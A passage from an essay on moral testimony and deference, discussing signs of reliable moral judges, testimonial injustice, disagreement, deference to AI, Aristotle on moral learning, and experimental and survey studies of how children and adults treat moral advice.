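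This is plausible for mistakes that come from not having thought about a question for long. But if philosophers divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, exactly half of them are right, so picking one at random is no better than tossing a coin. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, found, not very surprisingly, that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it.

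Consistency is easier to check than training. Someone who condemns an act on Monday and excuses the same act on Tuesday has made at least one mistake. But a person can be consistently wrong, and Singer and Korsgaard could each be perfectly consistent and still disagree. People who don't live by their own verdicts are also hard to assess. Pierson mentions research in which professional ethicists were more likely than other people to think that one should give to charity, but didn't give more. McGrath compares them with doctors who smoke outside the hospital. We already know that the doctors have medical knowledge, so their smoking doesn't make us doubt it, but we don't already know that the ethicists have moral knowledge.

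Relevant experience seems more promising. Sliwa describes Anna, who tries hard to be polite but can't always tell whether an email she has written is rude. Two emails that look much the same to Anna strike her friend as clearly different in tone, which explains how Anna could come to think her friend is the better judge. Sliwa admits that background doesn't guarantee this skill. Someone from a large family can still be a poor judge of fairness. Experience can also make people less sensitive. A man who has worked in a slaughterhouse for twenty years knows far more about it than Eleanor's friend does, but he may have had to stop minding what he saw.

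Another sign is having nothing at stake. McGrath recalls Montaigne's remark that if you want to know who is being unfair in a quarrel, you should ask a passing stranger. The stranger won't favour either side, but he may know nothing about the relationship and not care enough to think about it. People with nothing at stake also often lack relevant experience, because those who know most about a kind of mistreatment have usually suffered it and have a great deal at stake.

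The best sign of a reliable moral judge may be a record of verdicts that you first rejected and later accepted. McGrath suggests that if you have often disagreed with someone, and have usually come round to their view after more thought or experience, you can reasonably think that they are more likely to be right about your current disagreements. The member of parliament has this kind of evidence about her colleague. It is much better evidence than simple agreement, because someone who shares all your errors will always agree with you but can't build up such a record. If Eleanor is right 60% of the time and an independent judge 90%, they will disagree on 42% of questions. The judge will be right on 36% and Eleanor on 6%, so the judge will be right in six out of seven of their disagreements. If Eleanor thinks these disagreements over well, she should come to see that the judge was right in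 many of them.

But people can come to accept a view without getting closer to the truth. After a year in a sect, a woman may also accept many of the leader's claims that she once rejected. Later agreement is better evidence of an adviser's reliability when something other than the adviser changed the person's mind. If the member of parliament turned against the earlier wars after meeting refugees, that is better evidence of her colleague's reliability than if he talked her out of supporting them.

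Pierson and Gibert ask whether whole traditions could have a good record of moral judgement. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of their time, Bentham about animals and Mill about women. McGrath agrees that this would count in favour of utilitarianism, though one would have to compare the record of Kantians and others. Even a good record on whose interests matter might be little evidence of reliability on other questions, such as whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save five. McGrath also thinks it is difficult to recognise reformers in advance, because when otherwise good people all take part in a practice, that looks like evidence that nothing is wrong with it.

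### Whose word people take

Prejudice affects who seems believable. Karen Jones's Peter, for example, ought to trust his female housemates about what is sexist. Suppose one of them is right about 80% of such remarks, but Peter thinks that women are oversensitive and treats her word as no better than a coin toss. When she tells him that a colleague's joke was sexist, his confidence should rise from 0.50 to 0.80, but it stays at 0.50. If a second, equally reliable housemate independently says the same, it should reach 0.94, but it still doesn't change. Philosophers call it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credit than she deserves. It wrongs the speaker, and it also keeps Peter from learning something about his colleague.

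The indirect signs can make matters worse. Peter may discount what his housemates say because they have an interest in the question, and overlook his own interest in not finding out that his friends are sexist. He never takes their verdicts seriously enough to think them over, so he won't come to agree with any of them, and they can't build up a track record with him. If men do most of the talking at his office, he may hear one man's opinion repeated by a dozen colleagues and mistake it for a dozen independent judgements.

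To correct for this, Peter could ask himself whether he would have dismissed a man with the same experience of the office, and trust his housemates more if he wouldn't have. He doesn't have to believe every accusation. Sliwa allows that a woman might see sexism where there is none.

### When someone disagrees with you

People often hear moral testimony after they have made up their minds. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair distinguish testimony that supplies a new judgement from testimony that casts doubt on one you already have. The second kind is *higher-order evidence*, evidence about whether you responded properly to the evidence you had. In their example, you quickly work out that your share of a restaurant bill is £17.88, but nine other diners, equally good at arithmetic, all get £17.99, and it would be strange to remain as confident as before.

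Lee and colleagues explore the view that it is never reasonable to *form* a moral judgement on someone's word, but sometimes reasonable to *revise* one. This view fits the most prominent arguments for pessimism surprisingly well. Suppose Eleanor thought that eating meat was fine, and her friend's disagreement leaves her unsure. She hasn't acquired a new moral belief that she might fail to understand or might hold without the appropriate feelings. Lee and colleagues think that an appeal to autonomy could do more to rule out revising as well, though they don't find even that connection straightforward. They also tentatively conclude that moral testimony doesn't call for revision in quite the same circumstances as other testimony, which may count somewhat against the view.

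In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz says that when someone disagrees with you, you can become less confident, suspend judgement, or switch to the other person's belief. Only switching is moral deference, so a pessimist about moral deference can object to it and still accept the other two.

In a 2010 book, Hills argued that you shouldn't revise a moral belief just because someone disagrees. Your friend's belief that eating meat is wrong may be evidence that it is, but it can't be part of the explanation of *why* it is, and Hills wants moral beliefs to rest on the reasons that make them true. Fritz replies by comparing Ephraim and Wanda, who both think carefully about those reasons. The only difference is that Wanda becomes slightly less confident if she learns that most people who have thought about a question for longer than she has disagree with her. She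 can still believe everything Ephraim believes, explain it as well as he can, and act for the same reasons, so her humility doesn't reduce her moral understanding.

Suspending judgement does have a drawback, since you can't understand why a claim is true while you don't believe it. But people also suspend judgement when they need time to think about a hard argument, and Hills can hardly object to that. Fritz adds that anyone who wants to understand moral truths should also want to avoid *seeming* to understand moral falsehoods, and other people's disagreement can be a sign that she is doing so.

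It is harder to explain why Eleanor should stop at suspending judgement. Suppose she is right 60% of the time, and an independent judge who is right 90% of the time tells her, contrary to her own view, that eating meat is wrong. Her confidence that it is wrong should then be 6/7, or about 0.86. It would be odd to allow her that much confidence but forbid her the belief. Fritz suggests that the standards for outright belief might be much stricter in morality than the standards for confidence. This is consistent, but it leaves pessimists with little to object to, since Eleanor could still be 86% confident, avoid meat, and tell others that eating it is probably wrong.

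When two people who disagree are equally reliable, neither has a reason to switch. If both are right 80% of the time, someone with no view of her own should go back to 0.50. McGrath has argued that on controversial moral questions, we have no reason to think we are less likely to be mistaken than those who disagree with us. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* challenges this, arguing that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality, for example, are now in a position to think they are better placed than their opponents. That may well be true, but the opponents will probably say the same about themselves. Unless the claim is supported by something besides the disputed verdict, such as evidence that the opponents have never talked to a gay couple, it is only a way of dismissing people.

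### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Suppose Eleanor has found a better moral judge than herself. She could let the judge's verdict replace her own reasons or add it to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers this choice for AI systems that outperform human experts. *Preemptionism*, which Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, is the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons. The main argument for it is that if an authority's track record shows she is more reliable than you are, mixing in your own reasons can only make you less accurate.

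Mixing in her own opinions will make Eleanor less accurate if it means overruling the judge. If she always follows a judge who is right 90% of the time, she will be right 90% of the time too. If she goes with her own opinion in half of their disagreements, she will be right only 75% of the time. But she can instead give her opinion the weight that her 60% record deserves. She will then be about 0.93 confident in the judge's answer when they agree and 0.86 confident when they don't. She will still accept the judge's answer every time, so she will be right just as often, but she will have a better idea of when the judge is more likely to be mistaken. So Eleanor has good reason to keep considering her own reasons, even though the judge's track record is a good argument against overruling the judge.

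A preemptionist has a stronger argument when the judge has already considered the hearer's reasons. Suppose Eleanor is inclined to eat meat because the farms near her village treat their animals well, but her friend judges that eating meat is wrong. If her friend took such farms into account, Eleanor would count them twice by weighing them against that verdict. But if her friend had never heard of them, Eleanor has a reason to add.

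Lange prefers adding to replacing, partly because authorities do overlook things, and he thinks that people are especially likely to assume that a very accurate AI system has already considered whatever they know. He also takes up Jennifer Lackey's objection that preemptionism can trap people in corrupt communities, since someone who has set aside her own reasons has little left with which to question a bad authority. He thinks that AI systems make this worse because they show no hesitation and give no reasons in the way people do. (That describes a program that classifies X-rays better than it describes a chatbot, which will readily offer reasons, though they may not be what produced its answer.)

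On Lange's account, you should defer to an AI system that is a recognised authority unless one of these conditions holds:

- The question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- You have reasons of your own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

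When none of the conditions that block deference holds, you simply defer, so this view comes close to preemptionism in practice. Lange thinks that few current systems easily meet the requirements for such an authority, and his examples come mostly from medicine, finance and engineering. In morality the conditions would block deference much more often. To validate a system's moral verdicts, someone would need correct answers to compare them with, and users' ratings of its advice are moral judgements too. On a question like whether to eat meat, some comparably reliable authority will nearly always disagree.

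The last condition is the easiest for Eleanor to check. She can ask her friend whether she had thought about the farms near the village. If she hadn't, Eleanor can tell her about them and see whether she changes her mind.

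## Deferring while learning ethics

Eleanor can ask her friend about the farms near the village only because she already sees that it matters how farmers treat their animals. She probably learned this, as most people do, from adults who told her not to pull the cat's tail, long before she could say what was wrong with it. Pessimists usually excuse children for taking such things on trust. But if trust helps children develop the judgement that pessimists want adults to use, it may also help adults who still have something to learn.

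### Aristotle on a good upbringing

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that students should come to ethics with good habits. They should already know *that* certain acts are fine or shameful, which scholars call "the that". Aristotle thinks this is enough to start from, and that students don't yet need to know why, which scholars call "the because". He then quotes the poet Hesiod, who says that the best man works everything out for himself, a good man listens to sound advice, and a man who does neither is useless. Moderate pessimists could accept this ranking, since it makes listening second best but much better than doing neither.

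Aristotle holds that we acquire virtues by practice, as people become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. But he notes that you would seem to need to be just already in order to do just acts. He answers that a person can write a correct sentence by luck, or because someone tells him what to write, without yet knowing grammar. Similarly, a girl can return a borrowed knife because her mother tells her to, without yet being just. In *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, Burnyeat (1980) says such practice is meant to lead her to act knowingly, to choose such acts for their own sake, and to do them from a settled character.

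On Burnyeat's reading, the girl may believe that returning the knife is just because she was told so, but she hasn't learned this *for herself* until she values such acts for being just and so takes pleasure in doing them. As Smith (1988) explains, Burnyeat thinks that upbringing supplies knowledge as well as habits. The girl presumably learns something about justice by returning the knife and seeing how relieved its owner is.

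Later in the *Ethics*, Aristotle compares some people to beginners who can string together the words of a science but don't yet know it, because the science has to become part of them and that takes time. Burnyeat (1981) thinks these beginners are on their way to knowledge. Karl, who could only repeat "because he promised", was at about this stage.

So far a pessimist has little to object to, since the people who defer are beginners. But Aristotle also says that we should attend to the undemonstrated sayings of experienced and older people no less than to demonstrations, because experience has given them an eye for what is right. *Undemonstrated* sayings are close to what Hills calls pure moral testimony. Good habits don't make this advice unnecessary, either. *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle’s Ethics* argues that Aristotle distinguishes experience from habit and gives them different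 roles in moral development. A generous young man who has never lent money to a relative has the habit but not the experience, and he would do well to listen to his aunt, who has. (To attend to what she says isn't necessarily to believe it, so the passage doesn't settle the dispute about Eleanor.)

### How Nina learned to keep a secret

Aristotle doesn't describe in detail how someone gets from "the that" to "the because". Here is one way it could happen.

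Nina is seven. Her classmate Oskar stays the night and wets the bed, and on Monday she tells the whole class. Her father says that telling them was wrong. Nina believes him, but she is puzzled, because what she said was true, and until now she has only got into trouble for saying things that weren't.

She then acts on what her father told her. When Oskar cries at a film, she doesn't mention it at school, and her only reason is that her father wouldn't want her to. Oskar starts to tell her more, and she finds she likes being someone he confides in.

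Soon she has to judge cases her father hasn't mentioned. She rightly keeps quiet about her aunt's pregnancy. She also keeps quiet when Oskar tells her that an older boy is taking his lunch money, because this also seems like something he would hate people to know. When her father finds out, he says she should have told a teacher. Nina can't see the difference, but she takes his word again.

Nina's old rule, "don't tell people's secrets", no longer fits all the verdicts she has accepted. Over the next few years she accepts more verdicts, and eventually she sees the reasons behind them. Telling the class about the bed humiliated Oskar and helped nobody, whereas telling a teacher about the money would have protected him. The pregnancy was her aunt's news to announce. Nina no longer needs her father's word for these verdicts. If he changed his mind about Oskar and the bed, she would think he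 was wrong.

At fifteen she hears him entertain dinner guests with the story of how her brother failed his driving test and cried in the car park. Afterwards she tells him he shouldn't have told it. He says it was funny, and anyway it was true, and she reminds him about Oskar.

Nina ends up with first-hand knowledge, as in Hills's propagation, but only after deferring at least twice. If she had refused to believe her father until she saw why he was right, she would have had no reason to give up a rule that seemed to work. Li makes a similar suggestion in *Trust and Skepticism* (2022), a dissertation on children and moral testimony. In Li's example, a girl doesn't see why it is unfair to take the fun toy and leave her sister the boring one. She accepts her parents' word that it is, and with practice she gets better at recognising unfairness.

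A child may not get as far as Nina did. She needed chances to sort cases for herself, someone who noticed when she got them wrong, and a father whose verdicts were mostly right. A father who enjoyed gossip could have used the same method to teach her that it is fine to repeat anything true, and his corrections would have made her judgment worse.

### Peter, an adult beginner

Li complains that philosophers who excuse children for deferring don't make clear why children's dependence is more acceptable than adults'. The obvious answer, that children can't yet judge well for themselves, also applies to adults who are beginners about some part of morality, as Karen Jones's Peter is.

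In Jones's 1999 example, Peter sincerely opposes sexism but often can't recognise it, and his housemates sometimes object to things that seem harmless to him. Jones argues that Peter should accept their word before he sees their reasons.

Suppose a housemate tells Peter that a visitor was sexist because he explained the boiler to the women and not to Peter. Peter thinks the man was just being helpful, but his housemate has met many such men and noticed a pattern that Peter has never had to look for. He can ask for her reasons before believing her, and her answer may help. But if he believes her only when he can see the sexism for himself, he will accept only the cases he could have recognised without her, and he won't get any better at recognising the others. Taking her word for it gives him a reason to watch whom the next visitor talks to. Li reads Jones as suggesting that people who defer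 in this way can gradually sharpen their own moral perception.

A pessimist could reply that Peter doesn't have to *believe* his housemates to learn from them. He could treat each verdict as a hypothesis and look for evidence, as a student can learn from a worked solution without being sure it is correct. He would probably learn something this way, but it is easy to explain away what you find hard to see, and those are the cases Peter most needs to learn from. Li adds that our moral commitments often shape what we perceive, so much of the learning may be impossible until we have accepted some moral claim. The household also has to decide whether to invite the visitor back, and Peter has a vote long before he has finished learning.

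### When children believe adults about harm

If people learn morality this way, children should be fairly willing to believe what adults tell them about right and wrong, but much of developmental psychology suggests they aren't. According to *social domain theory*, which Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana developed, even preschoolers think hitting is wrong because it hurts the victim, whatever an authority says. Li reports a 2016 experiment in which American preschoolers saw other children raise their hands to indicate that hitting was good. Only 20% of the preschoolers went along with the other children on even one of four trials.

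Children are much easier to influence when an act is unfamiliar to them. Li and Harris (2017), in *The Role of Adult Testimony in Children's Moral Decision Making*, asked 124 children aged three to five about unfamiliar transgressions. The children judged them correctly on their own, but one or three adults saying otherwise affected their answers at every age. Li, Harris and Melissa Koenig found the same with Chinese and American children in 2019, and the Chinese children deferred more often.

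Li's dissertation tested which reasons children find persuasive. The experiment included 379 children aged three to five, 198 of them in the United States and 181 in China, as well as 180 adults. Each child heard three stories about an act with an invented name. In one of them Devon "mibs" Casey, who gets very upset and starts crying. The child then watched a video in which a woman answered questions about the story. What she said depended on the group to which the experimenters had randomly assigned the child:

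- In the first group, she said that mibbing was good because Devon could play with the new toy afterwards.
- In the second group, she said it was good "because I get to decide whether mibbing was good".
- In the control group, she only repeated facts from the story, such as who had done the mibbing.

In the control group, children called the act bad 88% of the time. This fell to 57% when the woman claimed the right to decide and 48% when she mentioned the toy. Adults called it bad at least 94% of the time whatever she said. The children also rated the acts on a scale from 0 (very good) to 3 (very bad), with these average results:

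| Children | Control | "I get to decide" | Devon gets the toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, aged 3 | 1.95 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| American, aged 4 | 2.03 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| American, aged 5 | 2.38 | 2.02 | 1.78 |
| Chinese, aged 3 | 1.94 | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| Chinese, aged 4 | 2.49 | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| Chinese, aged 5 | 2.49 | 2.28 | 1.75 |

The woman's claim to decide had little effect on five-year-olds in China and no statistically clear effect on those in the United States. (The effects on American four-year-olds were only marginal.) The reason about the toy still worked on five-year-olds in both countries. Li calls it a *utilitarian* explanation, but few utilitarians would accept it, since it includes Devon's pleasure and leaves out Casey's tears. The older children were harder to persuade by authority but still accepted a bad reason, so asking for reasons doesn't protect a hearer who can't tell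 good ones from bad.

The older children may also have realized that nobody can decide such things. *Children consider who and what when reasoning about rule changes* reports that Chinese children aged four to seven, like American children in an earlier study, thought that people couldn't change moral rules. A child can believe this and still trust adults to know what the rules are. The woman in the video claimed to *make* mibbing good, which is different from telling someone that it is good.

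To check whether the children were only being polite, the experimenter asked if it would be good or bad to mib someone at a playground, and invited each child to tell a puppet about mibbing. Children who had heard either reason were again more lenient than the control group, so they probably weren't just agreeing with the woman, though they may have wanted to be consistent with what they had said a minute before. Some may also have changed their minds about what mibbing was. When they had to pick a picture of it, children in the control group chose something harmful, such as taking the toy, 76% of the time, compared with 65% and 63% in the other groups. This difference is much smaller than the difference in their moral judgements, so reinterpretation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

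Li and Koenig have since published a paper that appears from its title to report the same experiment. The Social and Moral Learning Lab's *Publications* lists it under 2025.

Adults can also persuade children that a harmless act is wrong. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children’s Moralization of Novel Actions*, told seven-year-olds about aliens who did strange things that seemed to hurt nobody, such as painting their faces white. The children were more likely to call these acts wrong if an adult told them that the acts were disgusting or made people angry. Using a bad smell to make the children feel disgusted had no such effect. Testimony that appealed to a moral principle, for instance that the face painting really hurt others, was even more effective, and the children still held their new beliefs three months later.

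The children often explained their verdicts by saying that the acts harmed someone, whichever kind of testimony they had heard, and they frequently didn't seem to know what had changed their minds. Like someone with the fifth of Hills's abilities, they could give a reason for a verdict, but many had apparently made it up to fit a verdict they had accepted on other grounds. Nina's father should therefore be more impressed when she gets a new case right than when she can explain why she got an old one right.

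### Whom children trust

Children are selective about whom they trust on moral questions. Li cites research in which preschoolers preferred to take moral advice from people who had been helpful. Rottman and colleagues cite studies by Judith Danovitch and Frank Keil in which children thought emotionally sensitive people were better at solving moral dilemmas than very knowledgeable people. Kindness is a sensible sign for a child to use in deciding whom to trust, since unkind people more often have a motive to mislead her, though being kind doesn't make someone a good judge.

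Children defer to their parents more than to each other. When four- and six-year-olds discussed whether to keep a promise or help someone, they challenged their mothers less often than they challenged other children. *Seeing Gray in a World of Black and White* (Li and Kushnir, 2025) found that children also value people who approach moral dilemmas with humility, even before they can resolve such dilemmas themselves.

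Li's second experiment asked what children think of people who defer. The participants were 261 children aged four to six and 163 adults, again from the United States and China. They watched two women agree about something, for example that it was bad for Johnny to shove Brian. One said that she knew because she had thought about it to herself, and the other said that she knew because someone had told her. Other participants watched the women agree in the same way about what was inside a container, such as a sandwich in a paper bag. The question was which of them had the better reason. This is how often people chose the woman who had been relying on someone else's word:

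| | Shoving, sharing and similar acts | Contents of containers |
|---|---|---|
| American children | 45% | 50% |
| Chinese children | 34% | 38% |
| American adults | 7% | 74% |
| Chinese adults | 24% | 58% |

The adults, especially the Americans, thought much less of testimony about shoving than of testimony about sandwiches. The children didn't make this distinction. American children chose each woman about equally often, and Chinese children preferred the one who had thought for herself on both kinds of question. This is slightly surprising, because Chinese children had been more willing to defer in the 2019 study. But a child may think it is better to work things out for herself and still believe her teacher.

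The comparison between the moral and factual questions isn't quite fair, so it doesn't clearly show that people learn to see something wrong with moral deference as they grow up. You can work out that shoving is wrong by thinking about it, but you can't work out what is in a closed bag that way. One adult remarked that unless a speaker could investigate jars with her mind, she was just guessing. And as Sliwa would point out, an adult who knows that shoving is bad only because someone told her is ignorant of something very basic. One child made a similar point, saying, "You're supposed to know kindness." A better test would use a hard moral question and a factual question that people can also settle by thinking, such as a sum.

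### Trust that leads in either direction

These experiments show that young children form moral beliefs, some of them lasting, on other people's word, but not that the children were justified in doing so. The woman in Li's videos was wrong about mibbing, so the children who believed her gained no knowledge, and Casey's tears should perhaps have made them doubt her.

A child can still gain moral knowledge from honest parents, even if she would have believed the opposite from someone else. As with Williamson's flat-earth society, it matters how easily that could have happened. Few parents would tell a child that it is good to make her friend cry, and children are hard to persuade about hitting in any case. She can know such things even if an experimenter with a video could have confused her about mibbing.

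The first experiment is not evidence against deference either. The adults in it rejected the testimony of a stranger who approved of making a child cry and gave a weak reason. Eleanor's friend has a good record and is not claiming anything so implausible.

### What happens to people who always ask

The argument for deferring as a beginner assumes that the beginner will eventually stop. Suppose that Nina's cousin Leo asks his mother what to do every time he hears a secret, and always follows her advice, which is always right. By fifteen he has behaved better than Nina, who made several mistakes. But Aristotle thought that people become good at what they practise, and Leo has mostly practised asking his mother and has never had to judge a case himself.

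Covaci's objection to recurrent deference applies to Leo, who has missed hundreds of chances to develop his judgement. People might also lose judgement they once had. Imagine a senior nurse who used to decide for herself how to handle difficult conversations with families, but for the last ten years has sent every such question to the hospital's ethics adviser. She may now answer these questions more slowly and less well than she used to. The hospital should worry more that she may also have become worse at noticing when there is a question to ask. If she no longer sees that an old man is agreeing to an operation only to please his son, she won't ask the adviser about it, and even a good adviser won't be able to help.

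Some indirect evidence might support this worry. *Authority and moral reasons* describes *authoritarian* parents, who demand obedience, as less effective at promoting moral development than *authoritative* parents, who are also firm but more inclined to explain themselves. But these parents may differ in many other ways, including how warm they are, and authoritative parents also expect children to take their word for things. Li mentions a 1982 study in which children aged five to nine debated how much to share, and their moral reasoning had improved modestly two months later. This suggests that arguing helps, but not that deferring does harm. To show that judgement decays through disuse, researchers would have to compare people who habitually defer with similar people who don't, and follow both groups for years rather than for a single session or three months.

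The worry also depends on how much a person defers. Leo is unusual, because in ordinary life people rarely have time to consult anyone. Eleanor can take her friend's word about meat and still have to decide for herself that evening whether to interrupt a boring story, how much to tip, and whether to mention that her host's son has been smoking. Leo's mother could quite easily give him practice by asking what he thinks before she answers. She would also learn which cases he gets wrong, which she can't do while she makes all the decisions.

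Some children clearly outgrow their teachers. Li describes research on children who became vegetarians for the sake of the animals, although their families and communities ate meat. Perhaps they had learned at home not to be cruel, and then saw that this applied to eating meat. Or perhaps they had only exchanged one authority for another, since Li says they relied on a source outside the family. Their parents could try to find out which it was by asking them about a related case, such as wearing leather shoes.

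## Surveys of how people judge moral deference

In Li's second experiment, adults had a low opinion of a woman who knew that shoving was bad only because someone had told her. This suggests that other people share some philosophers' sense that moral deference is odd. If only people who write about moral testimony had this reaction, there would be much less to explain.

Surveys can also show what the reaction depends on. Suppose people distrust a friend's moral judgments only because they think people often disagree or lie about morality. They would presumably distrust a friend's views on used cars for the same reasons, so pessimists couldn't cite the reaction as a sign that morality is special.

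### What a friend can tell you about a painting or an action

In *Why don't we trust moral testimony?*, Andow (2019) presents what he describes as the first survey to compare moral testimony with ordinary factual testimony. He recruited participants in October 2016 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The final sample was 301 people, about 30% of whom had studied some philosophy at university.

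Andow randomly assigned each participant to one of three claims: that a particular painting is large, that a particular painting is beautiful, or that a particular action is immoral. He calls claims like the first *descriptive*. Participants imagined learning the claim from a friend and from "firsthand experience", and answered two questions about each source:

- **Legitimacy:** Is it legitimate to rely solely on this source when you form your own opinion?
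- **Knowledge:** If you base your opinion solely on this source, do you know whether the claim is true?

They answered on a scale from −100 (completely illegitimate, or definitely don't know) to 100 (completely legitimate, or definitely do know). These are the averages, rounded:

| | Painting is large | Action is immoral | Painting is beautiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate to rely on firsthand experience | 47 | 31 | 56 |
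| Legitimate to rely on a friend | −1 | −32 | −48 |
| Know from firsthand experience | 46 | 37 | 53 |
| Know from a friend | 47 | −22 | −38 |

On average, people thought that a friend's word was as good as firsthand experience for knowing that a painting is large, but not enough for knowing that an action is immoral.

The answers about legitimacy are harder to interpret. Participants thought it less legitimate to rely on a friend about immorality than about size, but they also had more doubts about firsthand experience of immorality. Replacing firsthand experience with a friend's word lowered the rating by 48 points for size and 63 points for immorality, but the difference between these drops wasn't statistically significant. People may simply be more cautious about moral opinions, wherever they come from.

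The questions also don't quite match the philosophical debate. Pessimists want Eleanor to think for herself about whether eating meat is wrong, which may not be the same as having "firsthand experience" of an action's immorality. Andow also didn't say what the action was. Participants had good reason to deny that a friend's word gives knowledge if they imagined an abortion, but much less reason if they imagined a mugging.

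### Disagreement, deception and moral facts

Andow also asked participants about three things that might explain the asymmetry: how often people disagree about such claims, how often people are deceptive about them, and whether there is a fact of the matter. Participants thought disagreement and deception were both more common about morality than about size. For instance, they thought people pose as good judges of whether an action is moral much more often than as good judges of whether something is large.

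Andow used *mediation analysis* to find out whether these beliefs explained the ratings. This method estimates how much of one variable's effect on another goes through a third variable. He illustrates it with an imaginary finding that people who study philosophy die young. Perhaps studying philosophy leads people to sit all day, which shortens their lives. You could test this by measuring how much everyone sits and comparing philosophers with other people who sit just as much. If the philosophers still die younger, but by only two thirds of the original difference, sitting may account for the other third.

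Here is how the calculation works for disagreement. On a standardised scale, the difference in legitimacy between relying on a friend about size and about immorality was 0.28. Perceived disagreement was 0.42 higher for immorality than for size, and each extra unit of perceived disagreement went with a fall of 0.24 in legitimacy. Multiplying 0.42 by 0.24 gives about 0.10, which is 36% of the difference. The figure for deception was 35%. (These can't be added together, because people who expect more disagreement may also expect more deception.)

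Neither belief seemed to explain the answers about knowledge, which were the clearer result. The estimates were 6% for disagreement and 5% for deception, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The two beliefs may explain part of the less clear result.

The survey was not a fair test of the third explanation. Its example of a moral disagreement was whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and its example of a descriptive one was whether the Empire State Building is large. Participants were more inclined to see a fact of the matter about hitting people, but Andow warns that this is probably due to his choice of examples. If he had asked about euthanasia and the building's exact height, the results might well have been reversed.

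The participants who answered the moral questions mostly thought there was a right answer about hitting people, but on average they denied that a friend's word gives moral knowledge. McGrath found roughly this combination puzzling for moral realists, and it seems people who have never read her work can hold both views.

### Earlier surveys about art

*Aesthetic Testimony*, by Meskin, Liao and Andow, had already surveyed how people respond to aesthetic claims made by others. According to Andow, participants who read film reviews were more confident in the reviewers' descriptive claims than in their aesthetic ones. In other studies, participants tended to deny that a person could *know* an aesthetic claim from testimony, but they didn't say that the person should lack confidence in it. Meskin and colleagues argue that their results don't support pessimism about the epistemic value of aesthetic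 testimony. Eleanor would also have something like confidence without knowledge if she became 86% confident that eating meat is wrong but didn't believe it.

In *Aesthetic Testimony and Experimental Philosophy*, Andow (2018) asked people whether it is legitimate to rely on a friend or an expert about a painting's beauty, and the average answer was no. Perceived disagreement and deception helped to explain people's answers about knowledge of beauty but not their answers about legitimacy. In the later survey, these factors helped to explain answers about legitimacy but not about knowledge. Andow sees no great conflict between the results, because a study can easily miss a real effect. That is fair, but the evidence for an explanation is weaker when it accounts for answers to a different question in each study.

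Beliefs about whether there are facts to disagree about may matter more for art. In the later survey, these beliefs accounted for 35% of the difference in legitimacy between beauty and size, and 17% of the difference in knowledge. Cova and colleagues surveyed over 2,000 people in 19 countries and found that most don't treat their own judgements of beauty as valid for everyone. If you think a painting is beautiful only to some people, it makes sense to doubt that a friend can tell you whether it is beautiful. It is much less natural to think that hitting people is wrong only to some people, so people may distrust testimony about art and testimony about morality for different reasons.

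In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), the philosopher Richard Wollheim says that judgements of aesthetic value, "unlike judgements of moral knowledge", must rest on firsthand experience. Andow's participants rated a friend's word lower for beauty than for immorality, but below the midpoint of the scale for both.

### What people think of Eleanor

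Brick tested people's reactions to Eleanor herself in two studies, with the predictions registered in advance. The first study recruited 451 US residents, though the reported statistics suggest that the analysis included only about 365 of them. Each participant read one of two versions of the story, both of which have Eleanor becoming a vegetarian. In one, her friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she thinks the matter through herself and agrees. In the other, she simply believes her friend.

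Participants rated their feelings about Eleanor from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The Eleanor who deferred averaged 2.86, and the one who thought it through averaged 3.60. Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, whether she was "being true to herself". The average was 2.50 when she deferred and 3.82 when she thought it through.

The second study repeated this with seven-point scales and added two stories in which Eleanor doesn't know how to cook meat well. A friend tells her to use a searing pan, and she either believes her friend or looks into the matter first. Of the people who took part, 893 passed a comprehension check. The averages were:

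| | Feelings about Eleanor | True to herself |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics of meat, thinks it through | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Ethics of meat, defers | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Cooking meat, looks into it | 4.94 | 5.60 |
| Cooking meat, defers | 4.94 | 4.85 |

Deferring made people feel less positively about Eleanor when the question was moral, but not when it was about cooking. Even so, people didn't disapprove of her much. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, the Eleanor who deferred about ethics scored neutral in the second study and just below neutral in the first. These scores don't fit very well with the view that what she does is *unacceptable*, and fit better with moderate pessimism.

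### Other differences between the stories

In the moral story, Eleanor asks her friend "rather than thinking further", a phrase from Hills's original example. The cooking story has no such phrase. Readers may therefore have rated Eleanor lower for being lazy about a question she recognized as important, and not for trusting her friend. This would be easy to check by removing the phrase from the moral story, or by adding to the cooking story that Eleanor asked her friend rather than looking it up.

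The consequences also differ, since one Eleanor gives up a food she has always enjoyed and the other at most buys a different pan. People might also think less of someone who moved to another city because a friend said the weather was better there, although the weather isn't a moral matter.

Participants' own opinions of the friend's claim seem to matter too. The raw difference in feelings toward the two Eleanors who deferred was 0.83 points, but it fell to 0.39 when Brick controlled for how much participants agreed with the claim. Disliking vegetarianism can't be the whole explanation, since the Eleanor who thought about meat also became a vegetarian and scored almost as well as the cooks. But people may mind deference more when it leads to a conclusion they reject. If so, they might judge an Eleanor less harshly when her friend tells her that it was wrong to laugh at the waiter's accent.

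### Does authenticity explain the reaction?

Brick tested Mogensen's hypothesis that people object to moral deference because it seems inauthentic, and a mediation analysis seems to support it. In the first study, deferring lowered participants' feelings about Eleanor by 0.72 points after adjusting for their own views on meat, and ratings of whether she was being true to herself mediated 0.53 points of this. In the second study, the figures were 0.68 and 0.48. Authenticity would account for roughly 70% of the effect in each study.

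But mediation analysis can't show that the ratings of authenticity *caused* the feelings. Brick randomly assigned people to stories, so we can be fairly confident that the stories caused the differences in both ratings. Nobody randomly assigned people to think that Eleanor was being true to herself, and the same numbers could have come about in other ways:

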